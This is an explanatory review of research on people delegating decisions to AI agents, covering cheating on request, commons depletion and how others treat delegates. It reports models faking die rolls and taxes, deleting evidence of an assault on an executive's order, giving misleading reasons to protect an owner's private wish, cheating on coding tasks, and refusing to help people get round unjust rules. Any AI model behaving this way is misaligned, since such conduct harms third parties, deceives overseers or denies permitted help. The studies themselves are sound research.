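| What the principal wanted | Delegate | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
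|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Person | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Honesty | Machine | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Partial cheating | Person | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Partial cheating | Machine | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Full cheating | Person | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Full cheating | Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

In the tax task, machines carried out 61% of the requests to declare nothing, compared with 26% for people. But both were equally likely to ignore such a request and declare everything. People often compromised by declaring part of the income, which machines rarely did. In the die-roll task, by contrast, machines obeyed requests that many people refused. Köbis and colleagues suggest that machines were more cautious about taxes than about die rolls because tax evasion breaks a well-known norm.

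People might also have complied more if refusing had cost them more than a few cents. An employee who refuses her manager may lose her job. About 40% of delegates in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment chose an unfair split that earned them more, although nobody had told them to.

### The swap test

Principals might write differently to a machine than to a person. Someone who tells a chatbot to report 6 every time might only hint to a stranger that she could use the money. If so, human agents might seem more honest than AI agents only because their instructions were vaguer.

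But Köbis and colleagues also gave machines the instructions that principals had written for people, and gave people the ones written for machines. Machines still carried out requests for full cheating, and many people still refused them. Differences in wording therefore don't explain the gap.

Missed hints probably don't explain the gap either. Some people may have looked honest only because they didn't notice a hint that a model picked up. But the researchers first sorted instructions by what the principals said they had wanted, and the result held when outside raters or GPT-4 sorted them by their text alone.

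### More cheating from the same requests

Suppose 10 of every 100 principals ask for full cheating. Human delegates who comply 30% of the time would cheat fully in 3 cases, while machines that comply 95% of the time would do so in 9.5, even though the principals are no greedier. To keep the total at 3, the number of principals asking machines to cheat would have to fall from 10 to about 3.

If we apply the tax results, the same 10 requests lead to 2.6 cases of full cheating when people carry them out and 6.1 when machines do. But 6.5 of the 10 lead to at least some cheating with either kind of delegate, so the harm depends on how much income is hidden by delegates who cheat partially. Suppose each principal earned $10 and these delegates declare half of it. The Red Cross then gets about $19 from the ten principals if people declare the income and about $13 if machines do.

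Machines also followed honest instructions slightly more reliably than people did. This affects the overall rate of underreporting because most principals in the tax task wanted honesty. Across all 1,390 instructions, about 20% of people's declarations left out some income, compared with 16% of machines' declarations, though some of the people may only have made mistakes. Machines declared no income at all about twice as often as people did (8% compared with 4%).

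These calculations assume that a principal keeps a delegate who refuses. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose a delegate after seeing its past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest delegates and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Do newer models refuse?

The compliance rates above are now mostly of historical interest, since the researchers last tested these models in January 2025. A year later, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models a more serious request in *I must delete the evidence*. Each model monitored staff messages at an invented bank and was told to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to meet the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model to delete the employee's messages.

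The models deleted messages in 105 of 160 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. The other twelve models deleted messages in at least half of their runs, and seven of them did so every time. Rivasseau used a single scenario and had no human comparison group, so the results show how much models differ but not whether they are more obedient than people.

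Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals are surprising because it had complied with 98% of the die-roll requests. A model that refuses to cover up an attack may still fake die rolls, so tests with shocking crimes are poor evidence about the small selfish acts that make up most social dilemmas.

Models also refuse some requests that most people would find reasonable. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. They may have been reacting to being asked openly to break a rule. An instruction such as "always report 6" mentions no rule, which might be one reason the older models followed it.

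The person delegating can also make a selfish request look authorised. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents largely stopped following a rule when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption or when the board ordered cost cuts.

Results for one model may not apply to the next one from the same company. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often 44 model versions cheated on coding tasks without being asked to. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of its 60 runs, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 100% for GPT-5.5. The only reliable way to find out whether a current model would fake die rolls for its owner is to give it the die-roll task.

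### When the principal leaves things out

An agent may act against other people even if its owner never mentions them. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a workplace where AI agents divided two tasks among four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, had each told a colleague in confidence that they wanted to avoid Bob because of harassment and sexist comments, but one of them had to work with him. Alice and Carol had told their agents, which could read these private messages, only to handle the assignments without waiting for approval.

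The agents had also been told not to reveal private information, while another agent kept pressing them for reasons. They could have declined to explain, or accepted the task with Bob. Of the 140 agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, for example about who was better suited to the task. Most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither agent gave in.

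Alice and Carol had a good reason to avoid Bob, so this isn't evidence of greed. But an agent might treat its owner's private wish to do less work the same way. She would then have plausible deniability without having to word an instruction carefully, because she gave none about it.

If an agent has no information about its owner's wishes, its choice depends on the model's own tendencies, which are fairly generous in the dictator game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found that eight models mostly split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. But trivial details changed some models' choices. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". Several models became more generous under a longer system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before the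 user's message.

Those models were dividing money between themselves and someone else, so no user stood to lose any. But in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), GPT-4o gave away 49 of 100 tokens even when the prompt said it was choosing for a user who might receive the tokens.

### How models act on words such as "selfish"

An owner can change this behaviour with a single word. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, play the dictator game. It gave away 46.4% of the money with no role, 49.1% in a generous role and 22.1% in a selfish one. The word "generous" had little effect because the model already gave away nearly half. Even in the selfish role, it gave away only a little less than the average person does. An owner who wants to keep everything would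 have to say so more explicitly.

The choice between similar words may matter too. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave the much older GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist and a ruthless equities trader. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated more in altruistic and cooperative roles than in selfish and competitive ones. It cooperated no more in the competitive role than in the selfish one. Someone who would be embarrassed to ask for a selfish agent might therefore ask for a competitive one and get an agent that cooperates just as little.

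Whoever runs the model can also change its generosity without changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues identified patterns in Llama's internal activity that differed between the generous and selfish roles, then strengthened or reversed them while the model played without an assigned role. In the trust game, where a player invests money with someone who may or may not return a share of the proceeds, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. This rose to 43.2% when the researchers pushed it in the generous direction and fell to 2.8% in the selfish direction. The prompt was the same in all three cases, so an owner could not have told from it what her agent would do.

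### Guessing what a model will choose

He and colleagues asked 300 Americans to make several choices themselves and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. They paid a bonus for accurate predictions.

| | People's own choice | People's prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens given away when the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
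| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

People expected GPT-4o to behave much as people do. Someone who left these decisions to it would have given away more money than they expected and cooperated far less. Terrucha and Köbis found a similar pattern when people delegated. The similarity may be a coincidence, because their participants kept full control over their agents. But the GPT-4o result shows that a model given vague instructions could produce such a pattern without any change in what people want.

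Participants also assumed that the model shared their tastes. For every 10 extra tokens a participant gave away, they predicted that GPT-4o would give away about 3.5 more. Frequent AI users were no more accurate in their predictions. In a later experiment, people predicted other people's choices much more accurately, guessing 56% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when the true rate was 55%.

GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, and newer models may choose differently. He and colleagues expect the second mistake to last longer, because people with different tastes who predict what the same model will choose can't all be right.

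They also show mathematically how such mistakes can make people delegate too much. In their theory, an owner's loss from delegating is the square of the gap between the AI's choice and the one she would want, but she notices only part of the gap. Suppose she notices half. Using a rule of thumb gives her a loss of 1, and studying the decision properly would give her a larger one. If the real gap is 2.1, her loss from delegating seems to be 1.05², or about 1.10, so she uses the rule of thumb. If developers improve the AI and the gap shrinks to 1.9, the loss seems to be only 0.95², or about 0.90. She therefore delegates, and her real loss rises from 1 to 1.9², or 3.61, even though the AI has become better at choosing what she wants.

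## What happens to a shared resource when many people send agents?

In simulations, agents built on language models often use up a resource that all of them need, particularly when the group is large or supplies are short. Some do so because they are instructed to be selfish, others because they misjudge how much they can take or put immediate needs ahead of future ones. No people delegated decisions to the agents in these simulations, so the results show what an instruction can lead to but not which instructions people would give.

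### A commons that can run out

In Willis and colleagues' common-pool resource game, each user chooses between restrained and heavy use in every round. When n users share a stock S, a restrained user takes S/2n and a heavy user takes twice that. The remaining stock, R, then regrows:

next stock = R + 2R(1 − R/K), up to a maximum of K

K is the most the resource can hold, and the researchers set it at 4n. Four users therefore start with a stock of 16.

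| Heavy users out of four | Each restrained user takes | Each heavy user takes | Stock left | Stock next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | – | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Heavy use always earns more in the current round but leaves less for later rounds. After a round with one heavy user, a restrained user can take about 1.7 instead of 2. If all four users take 4, nothing is left to regrow, and no one earns anything for the rest of the game.

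The formula also gives the share of users who must hold back for the stock to recover. When the stock is very low, whatever is left roughly triples each round. If a fraction f of the users hold back, they leave f/2 of the stock, so it can recover only if 3f/2 is more than 1. That requires more than two thirds of the users to hold back. With four users, one permanent heavy user shrinks the stock to about 7, and two eventually destroy it.

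### From instructions to populations

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies. Half the requests used a "collective" instruction, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half used a "selfish" one, with words such as "self-interested" or "opportunistic". The model described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into code. The code could react to how many others had cooperated, but could not identify or communicate with them.

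The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game. The strategies were programs that ran without further calls to a language model, so the researchers could test groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 over 20 rounds. Besides the common-pool game, they used a public goods game and a version of the collective-risk dilemma in which everyone receives 2 points in any round where at least half the players give up 1 point each.

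They then simulated 512 users who could change their model and their instruction. After playing four games, each user looked at one randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's setup if it had earned more. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and even the largest possible gap in earnings raised the chance only to 73%. But the simulation repeated this process 2,000 times, so small advantages added up.

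The table shows where the populations ended up. Efficiency is 0% for the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% for the highest.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4: efficiency | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Groups of 4: users with collective instructions | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 64: efficiency | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Groups of 64: users with collective instructions | 11% | 9% | 19% |

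In the common-pool game, 15% efficiency means the average user earned about 10 points over 20 rounds. She would have earned 42 if everyone had held back until the last round, and 4 if everyone had emptied the stock in the first. In groups of four, the average was about 39.

The populations that scored 23% for collective risk did no better than if nobody had contributed. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes still scores 24%, because the lowest possible total comes from narrowly missing the target.

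### Why large groups do worse

Suppose everyone in the common-pool game always holds back except one person, who always takes heavily. In a group of four, she earns about 46 points over 20 rounds instead of 40, and the other three drop from 40 to about 23 each. In a group of 64, she earns about 79, and the others lose less than 1 point each, too little for anyone to notice. But if a third of the group does the same, the stock runs out.

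A second reason, according to Willis and colleagues, is that cooperative users need to meet each other. If half of all users give collective instructions, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of such users. These groups do well, so other users copy their members. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of cooperative users, so users have no such success to copy.

The public goods result also depends on how the researchers scaled up the game. They doubled contributions at every group size, so each point a player gave returned half a point to her in a group of four but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. This is realistic for a resource that people use up as they share it, but less so for something like a software fix, which is worth as much to each user however many others have it.

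### Instructions don't settle the outcome

Collective instructions did not always preserve the shared resource. When all 64 strategies in a group came from Gemini with collective instructions, the group reached only about 50% efficiency in the common-pool game. In the collective-risk dilemma, groups did best when only about half the strategies were collective, because groups with a larger share contributed more than they needed to.

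Selfish instructions did not always ruin the common pool either. Groups of four Gemini strategies managed it well whatever their instructions. When the researchers made users much more likely to copy higher earners, 87% of users in groups of four ended up with a selfish Gemini agent, and efficiency rose to 94%. In a small group, a selfish agent that understands the game has good reason to leave something for later rounds.

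When told to be "collective" in the common-pool game, all three models wrote strategies closer to their selfish ones than to those they wrote when told to be altruistic, benevolent or prosocial. A person could therefore ask for cooperation in good faith and still get an agent that takes too much of the shared resource.

### What the collapse depends on

The simulated users care only about payoffs. This assumption has some support, since RC Trust reported that people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more. But those people were comparing their own earnings with and without an agent, not copying strangers. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that they left out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any motive besides payoff. When they weakened the tendency to copy higher earners, efficiency in groups of 64 was still only 19% to 26%. They did not test users who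 refuse to copy a selfish setup however well it pays.

The agents had only two options per round and could not talk, build a reputation or punish anyone. Small, cheap models set to low reasoning effort wrote their code, and stronger models might write better strategies. The researchers say their results indicate risks but do not predict what will happen in any real deployment.

The researchers who ran the simulation also chose the agents' instructions themselves. People who programmed agents for the collective-risk dilemma mostly aimed for the target, so a real population might start out much less selfish than the simulated one. The simulation suggests this might not last if selfish setups earn more and everyone can see it.

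### Short-sighted agents

Agents can also exhaust a commons when nobody has told them to be selfish. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early example, a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double. Starting from a full lake, each agent can catch 10 tons and the remaining 50 will grow back to 100, but if each catches 12, the remaining 40 will grow back only to 80.

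The instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation, and the agents could talk after each catch. Even so, most of the 15 models emptied the lake of fish within a month or two. GPT-4o, the best model, kept the fish from running out for all 12 months in 53% of runs.

Poor foresight seems to explain much of this. When Piatti and colleagues asked models on their own how much to catch, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Survival improved by an average of four months when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. They describe this as a form of moral reasoning based on the question "what if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate it.

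The researchers also added an agent that cared only about its own profit to a community of four that had already had three months to settle on a norm. Survival fell from 53% to 33%, a difference of only three runs out of 15. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

All these models are now obsolete, but newer ones can also make short-sighted choices. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a situation much like the tenants' shared battery from the start of this report. Four households could store their own solar power, share it, cut their use or draw on a common reserve. Each agent had to keep its own household supplied for as long as possible. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone, but the agents could not communicate with each other.

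After using their own solar power, the four households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night. The shared reserve regrew fastest when it was half full, and the researchers varied this peak rate. The agents sustained the reserve when the peak was at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round, but emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when the peak was only 9.17. In that case, demand would have matched supply if each household had cut its use by roughly half a kilowatt-hour out of 10.

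The agents harmed themselves as well as each other. At least 93% of the power they had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the game, mostly after the reserve had run out. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 5% less than the one before, but would drain it much as the agents did if they valued each round 10% less.

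Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse, although this benchmark uses simplified strategies that stay the same in every round. The agents may also have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrew or failed to coordinate. Whatever the cause, someone who reasonably asks her agent to keep the lights on could end up with less power than if the agent had been more restrained.

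### Does more reasoning help?

If poor planning is the problem, models should do better when they reason for longer. In the energy simulation, more reasoning effort greatly reduced the damage for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 Mini or Grok 4.3.

Reasoning can also make free-riding easier to spot. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. In one group, members could pay one token to either reward another member with one token or take three away from them.

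Llama-3.3-70B, which was not specially trained to reason, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and 5 or fewer 69% of the time. Its written explanations included explicit statements that giving nothing would maximise its payoff. Other reasoning models contributed between 9 and 13 tokens, though the researchers ran two of these only once because of the cost.

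Free-riding was o1-mini's best move in any single round, but over fifteen rounds it left the model with about 40 tokens per round, compared with 47 for Llama.

The difference between reasoning models and others may have been specific to that generation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models defected in one-round dilemmas whether or not they used reasoning. The study gave the models selfish goals, so it does not show what they would do for an owner who asked for fairness. It does suggest that an owner who asks for a high payoff can no longer count on an agent to be as generous as some older models were.

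### Which rules changed the outcome?

In GovSim, communication helped agents conserve the shared resource. Among the four most successful models, agents overused the resource about 22% more when they could not talk. Most of the messages agents sent were negotiations, and they usually agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found that electing a leader also helped in the same kind of game. Candidates proposed a policy, the group voted, and the winner reported on the catch each month. Elected leadership raised the group's total catch by 55% and more than doubled how long the resource lasted, although each agent still decided how much to take. Knowing the group's plan was evidently useful even when nobody could enforce it.

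Binding laws had more mixed results. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote laws as code and voted on them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes.

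When the lake could not feed all five, laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed expelling a member but then voted against it, especially if the ballot named the member. A starting fund of 100 units worked better, raising the share from 2.5% to 27.5%, because agents could vote to distribute it instead of deciding whom to expel. The power to make rules apparently helps less when every available rule badly hurts someone.

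The evidence on sanctions is hard to interpret. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, models that joined the group with rewards and punishments usually contributed more. But the models chose their group, so the more cooperative ones may have preferred the group with sanctions. One version of o3-mini joined that group every time and still contributed only 11 tokens. The models also relied much more on rewards than people did.

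Stronger evidence comes from simulations in which agents copy each other. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used a common-pool game in which agents could punish each other and adopted the strategies of higher earners. Cooperation emerged with several models. Copying spreads whichever strategies earn the most, and punishment can keep overuse from being one of them, so copying is not harmful in itself.

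Tewolde and colleagues found the same when they changed the rules in other ways. The changes that worked best were contracts, in which players agree to pay each other depending on what they do, and mediation, in which players can let a shared third party decide for them. Under these rules, selection for higher payoffs made cooperation more common, whereas in Willis and colleagues' large groups it made cooperation less common.

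The prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report shows how mediation works. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both have delegated to it. If only one has, it defects for that player. When the other player has delegated, a player gets 5 by delegating too and 3 by defecting on her own. When the other player hasn't, delegating earns the same as defecting. A purely selfish player therefore never earns less by delegating than by playing herself. As with Corazzini and colleagues' intermediary, this works only if the players can trust the mediator, here to follow its published plan.

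Generous examples and public contributions can help, but the effect may not last. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, placed programs that always gave everything in groups of ten. In groups without these programs, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Adding one program or making everyone's contributions public nearly stopped the decline, and adding two programs reversed it. When the other agents then played one round with strangers, having played with the generous programs made no significant difference to how much they gave. An operator who relies on this approach would have to keep the generous programs running.

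### Overloaded services in the real world

Automated programs already overload real shared services. The best-documented cases involve crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, here to collect training data for language models. Starting in January 2025, crawlers repeatedly disrupted SourceHut, a small site that hosts open-source code, for two weeks, and another disruption in March lasted a week (SourceHut, 2025). SourceHut's founder wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) that dealing with crawlers had taken 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week. Ryabitsev-Prime, who maintains servers for the Linux kernel project, replied that the account was accurate and that he spent most of his time on the same problem.

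To end the March disruption, SourceHut (2025) made visitors' browsers solve a small computing puzzle before they could see a page. The puzzles take almost no computing for a person who opens ten pages, but a lot for a crawler that opens millions. But in June 2026, crawlers got past the site's defences, and SourceHut (2026) temporarily switched off many of its web pages, which also affected ordinary users.

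Willis and colleagues cite the March case as evidence that AI systems already damage shared resources. It is good evidence that automated use can exhaust a service and harm people who had no part in it. But it provides very little evidence about whether delegation makes people more selfish, because companies and other organisations run crawlers to gather data, and nobody knows what their staff would have done without them. An operator might know about the damage and not care, or might never have checked.

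Coding agents are a closer match, because individual users send them to do work on a shared host. When SourceHut (2026) announced a ban on most AI-assisted work in August 2026, it said that projects written mainly by AI tended to use unusually large amounts of computing. They set up complicated automatic tests, produced more code and uploaded changes more often, which could cause outages. The puzzle for browsers would not slow such agents down much, since it does not apply to logged-in users or to the tools programmers use to upload code.

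SourceHut gave no usage figures, and said that crawlers caused more outages and that its reasons for the ban were mainly political and ethical. Its account also doesn't establish who is responsible for the extra load. Some users may know that their agents waste a free service and not mind, while others may never have looked at the tests their agents set up. To distinguish these cases, a host would have to compare the same users' consumption before and after they started using agents, and find out what they had asked the agents to do and whether they changed anything once they saw how the extra load affected others.

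## How do other people treat someone who delegates?

Delegation can undermine cooperation even if the people who delegate stay just as generous, because others may treat an agent worse than its owner. Suppose two neighbours each pay $10 a month towards a shared garden. One of them has an AI agent take over her payments and tells it to pay $10 at first, then match whatever the other neighbour paid the month before. The other neighbour expects a machine to pay less, so she pays only $7. The agent then pays $7 too, which seems to confirm her suspicion. Payments have fallen by 30%, even though the neighbour who delegated gave fair instructions.

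### When ChatGPT decides for the partner

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested how 2,905 online participants reacted to AI agents that decide for people. Participants played in pairs, and ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players, who still received the payoff. They played the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a trust game and a coordination game. In the trust game, the sender could pass on 2 of their 5 units, and the experimenter tripled the units passed on. In the coordination game, each player picked one of five planets, and both earned more if they picked the same one.

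When participants could find out whether ChatGPT had decided for their partner, they made one choice in case the partner had decided and another in case ChatGPT had. The table compares these choices.

| | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who trust the receiver | 74% | 62% |
| Units returned to a trusting sender, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
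| Cooperation in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picking the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Mistrust explains part of this, since participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. But it can't explain why receivers returned less in the trust game, because they were deciding what to do if the sender had already trusted them. They apparently felt less obliged to repay trust when ChatGPT had made the sender's decision, even though the money would go to a person. Participants also said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other player.

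Participants don't seem to have been punishing people for delegating. In some pairs, ChatGPT took over at random, and participants were about as prosocial towards those partners as towards partners who had chosen to delegate. Tailoring ChatGPT's choices to its owner's personality made no difference either. But participants made the two choices side by side, which may have exaggerated the gap by suggesting that they should treat the two cases differently.

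The effect on earnings also depends on what the machine does. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers isolated people's reactions by pairing one participant's choices when facing ChatGPT with another's. Average payoffs were 6% lower than when they paired choices made when facing people, with losses ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

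But ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, which more than offset people's reactions in those games. The prisoner's dilemma paid 5 each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 8 and the other player got 1. At the rates in the table, two people playing for themselves earn about 4.4 each on average. If one of them delegates to ChatGPT, the average rises to 4.7, but the one who delegated gets only 3.0 while the other player gets 6.5.

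A less cooperative model would reverse this. If a model cooperated only 10% of the time here, as GPT-4o did in He and colleagues' experiment, the principal would earn 5.2 and the other player 2.5, an average of 3.8.

### Do people blame the principal?

People disapprove of machines dividing money, but this does not seem to make them keener to punish the person who delegated the decision. Of Niszczota and Antoniou's 2,658 participants, 1,153 judged the dictator game. They rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a language model made them. These included every split that favoured the dictator, but also the equal split, whose rating fell almost as much as any other. People therefore seem to object partly to a machine making the decision at all.

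The other 1,505 participants, all in the United States, rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. On average, they considered it more appropriate to reject a language model's offer than the same offer from a person. But the difference came from offers that gave the responder more than half. For low offers, it was not significant.

Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a machine should not be too generous with its owner's money. If it offers 8 out of 10, the owner keeps only 2, although she gets nothing if the other player rejects the offer. An owner may therefore face more disapproval for a stingy offer from her machine than for one she made herself, but no greater risk of rejection. Dvorak and colleagues' participants likewise accepted almost equally low offers from ChatGPT and from people.

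Whether a principal can escape punishment by using a machine is a separate question. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) gives the example of Lufthansa, which blamed its automated booking system when its fares jumped after a competitor went bankrupt in 2017. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms.

In one experiment, 149 people solved logic puzzles that determined another participant's pay. Each could use their own answers or delegate. Half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm that was as accurate as the participants. The person whose pay was affected could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

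After a failure, participants gave an average of 8.5 units to decision-makers who had relied on their own answers and 13.0 to those who had delegated to the algorithm. When the delegate was a person, the averages were 7.3 without delegation and 8.3 with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Delegating did not significantly affect rewards after a success. In the published version, Feier and colleagues (2022) conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment more easily than human delegates do.

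The evidence for this is weak. The researchers tested each increase separately, but the claim depends on whether the increase was larger with the algorithm than with a person. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference between the two increases at least this large about one time in five. The decision-makers also gained nothing from a wrong answer, so they were not being selfish. People may forgive someone for a software mistake but not for using software to take their money.

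In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants give up some of their own money to punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice. They punished selfish people less when the advice had been selfish, and more when it had been prosocial, than when there had been no advice. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although participants held people who had followed an AI more responsible.

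This suggests that an AI can provide an excuse, but not a better one than another person can. Someone who asks for selfish behaviour differs from someone who receives selfish advice, because the idea was her own. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment with a computerised die is closer to delegation. Dictators who left the choice to the die avoided some of the punishment, but they could not tell it what to do. None of these experiments let people punish a principal who had told a language model to be selfish, so how much punishment she would avoid remains unknown.

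### Which agents do people cooperate with?

People cooperate with some machines as readily as with each other. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and the two exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played against other people, and the rest against GPT-4 agents with one of three personalities. Selfish agents looked after their own payoff, cooperative ones tried to help their partner, and fair ones balanced both players' interests while slightly favouring their own.

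Students who knew they were facing machines cooperated with fair agents about as often as other students cooperated with people. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and even less with selfish ones.

The cooperative agents did worse even though they always kept their promises and the fair ones sometimes broke theirs. After the game, students who had faced cooperative agents were split on whether other people would return the agents' kindness or exploit it. Those who had faced fair agents generally expected others to cooperate. The researchers suggest that people follow a norm of returning cooperation, and that a partner who cooperates unconditionally doesn't fit that norm. An agent that sometimes defects may also seem more intelligent, and perceived intelligence was associated with higher cooperation. But the students gave these opinions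 after playing, so their choices may have shaped their opinions instead of the other way around.

The experiment does not describe the agents as playing for anyone, which may have made students more willing to exploit them. Dvorak and colleagues' participants knew that ChatGPT was playing for a person and still cooperated less with it, so knowing that an agent represents someone evidently doesn't remove the problem. However, the participants received no feedback between games, so they could not learn that ChatGPT always cooperated.

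This result gives people who delegate a reason not to ask their agents for unconditional generosity. In a single prisoner's dilemma with Dvorak and colleagues' payoffs, an agent that always cooperates earns its owner only 1 whenever the other player defects. The Chinese students' behaviour suggests that seeing how generous the agent is won't reliably stop other players from defecting.

### When people don't know whether others used AI

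Outside the laboratory, people often can't tell whether a machine is involved. Dvorak and colleagues recreated this by letting some participants delegate secretly. Their partners had to make one choice without knowing whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. They behaved as if they faced a person, even though they generally expected others to delegate.

Secrecy also made delegation slightly more common. Participants delegated 41% of decisions when it was hidden and 38% when their partner would know. The rates were 55% and 51% for the decision to trust someone with money, but only 28% and 24% in the stag hunt, and at least 20% in every situation. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people kept control in the stag hunt because they didn't want to risk ChatGPT failing to cooperate. Participants may have hidden their delegation to avoid a bad reaction, but they had another reason to delegate whether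 or not it was hidden, because those who delegated didn't have to write a justification.

Partners would have had trouble telling from the choice alone that someone had delegated to ChatGPT. In a separate test, 647 people tried to pick out ChatGPT's choice from a pair. They did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they could also read the written justifications, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game.

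A more recent paper, *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), found that the possibility that others might use AI can reduce cooperation. Its experiment studied consulting AI, which differs from delegating because the person still makes the final decision and can ignore the advice. All participants in the main comparison were forbidden to use AI. Half knew that this applied to everyone in their group of four, and the other half knew that some members might be allowed to use it.

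In the public goods game, average contributions were 9.5 out of 20 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.4 when others might use it, a drop of 22%. The second game was a weakest-link game. Each of the four members divides 20 hours between a private project and a group project. She earns 1 unit for each hour she spends on the private project. Every member also earns 1.6 units for each hour that the lowest contributor spends on the group project. If all four give 20 hours to the group project, each earns 32 units. If one gives nothing, she earns 20 units and the three who gave 20 hours earn nothing.

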